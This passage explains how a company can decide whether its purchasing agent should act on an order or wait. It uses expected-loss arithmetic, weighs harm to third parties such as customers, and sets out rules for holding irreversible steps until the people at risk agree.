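If a test with planted files shows that compliance does no better than the first reviewer, the company should stop delaying reversible steps until compliance gives its verdict. It should keep irreversible steps on hold until it finds a reviewer who does better.

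### When somebody else bears the loss

The purchasing department saves $60 by letting the agent act on the order and schedule, and by its own estimate risks an average of $36.80. If a rejection also costs a customer $5,000, because sales promised delivery in March based on the schedule, the expected loss rises by $200 and waiting becomes much cheaper than acting. The purchasing department might never notice the extra $200 because it isn't in its budget.

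Posner's opinion adds harm to third parties to whichever side of the formula it belongs on. The same applies here, because waiting can also harm outsiders, such as a customer whose production stops for lack of parts. *Proactive Service Agents* recommends fixing the weights for different kinds of harm in advance or reporting each kind separately. Otherwise, a department could choose weights that favor the action it already wanted to take.

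By default, the people who would bear the loss should estimate it, and the agent should wait unless they have agreed to the risk. Sales could accept the risk for an ordinary customer but refuse it for one whose factory would have to close. If the company can't ask the people at risk, it should hold any step whose effects on them it can't fully repair.
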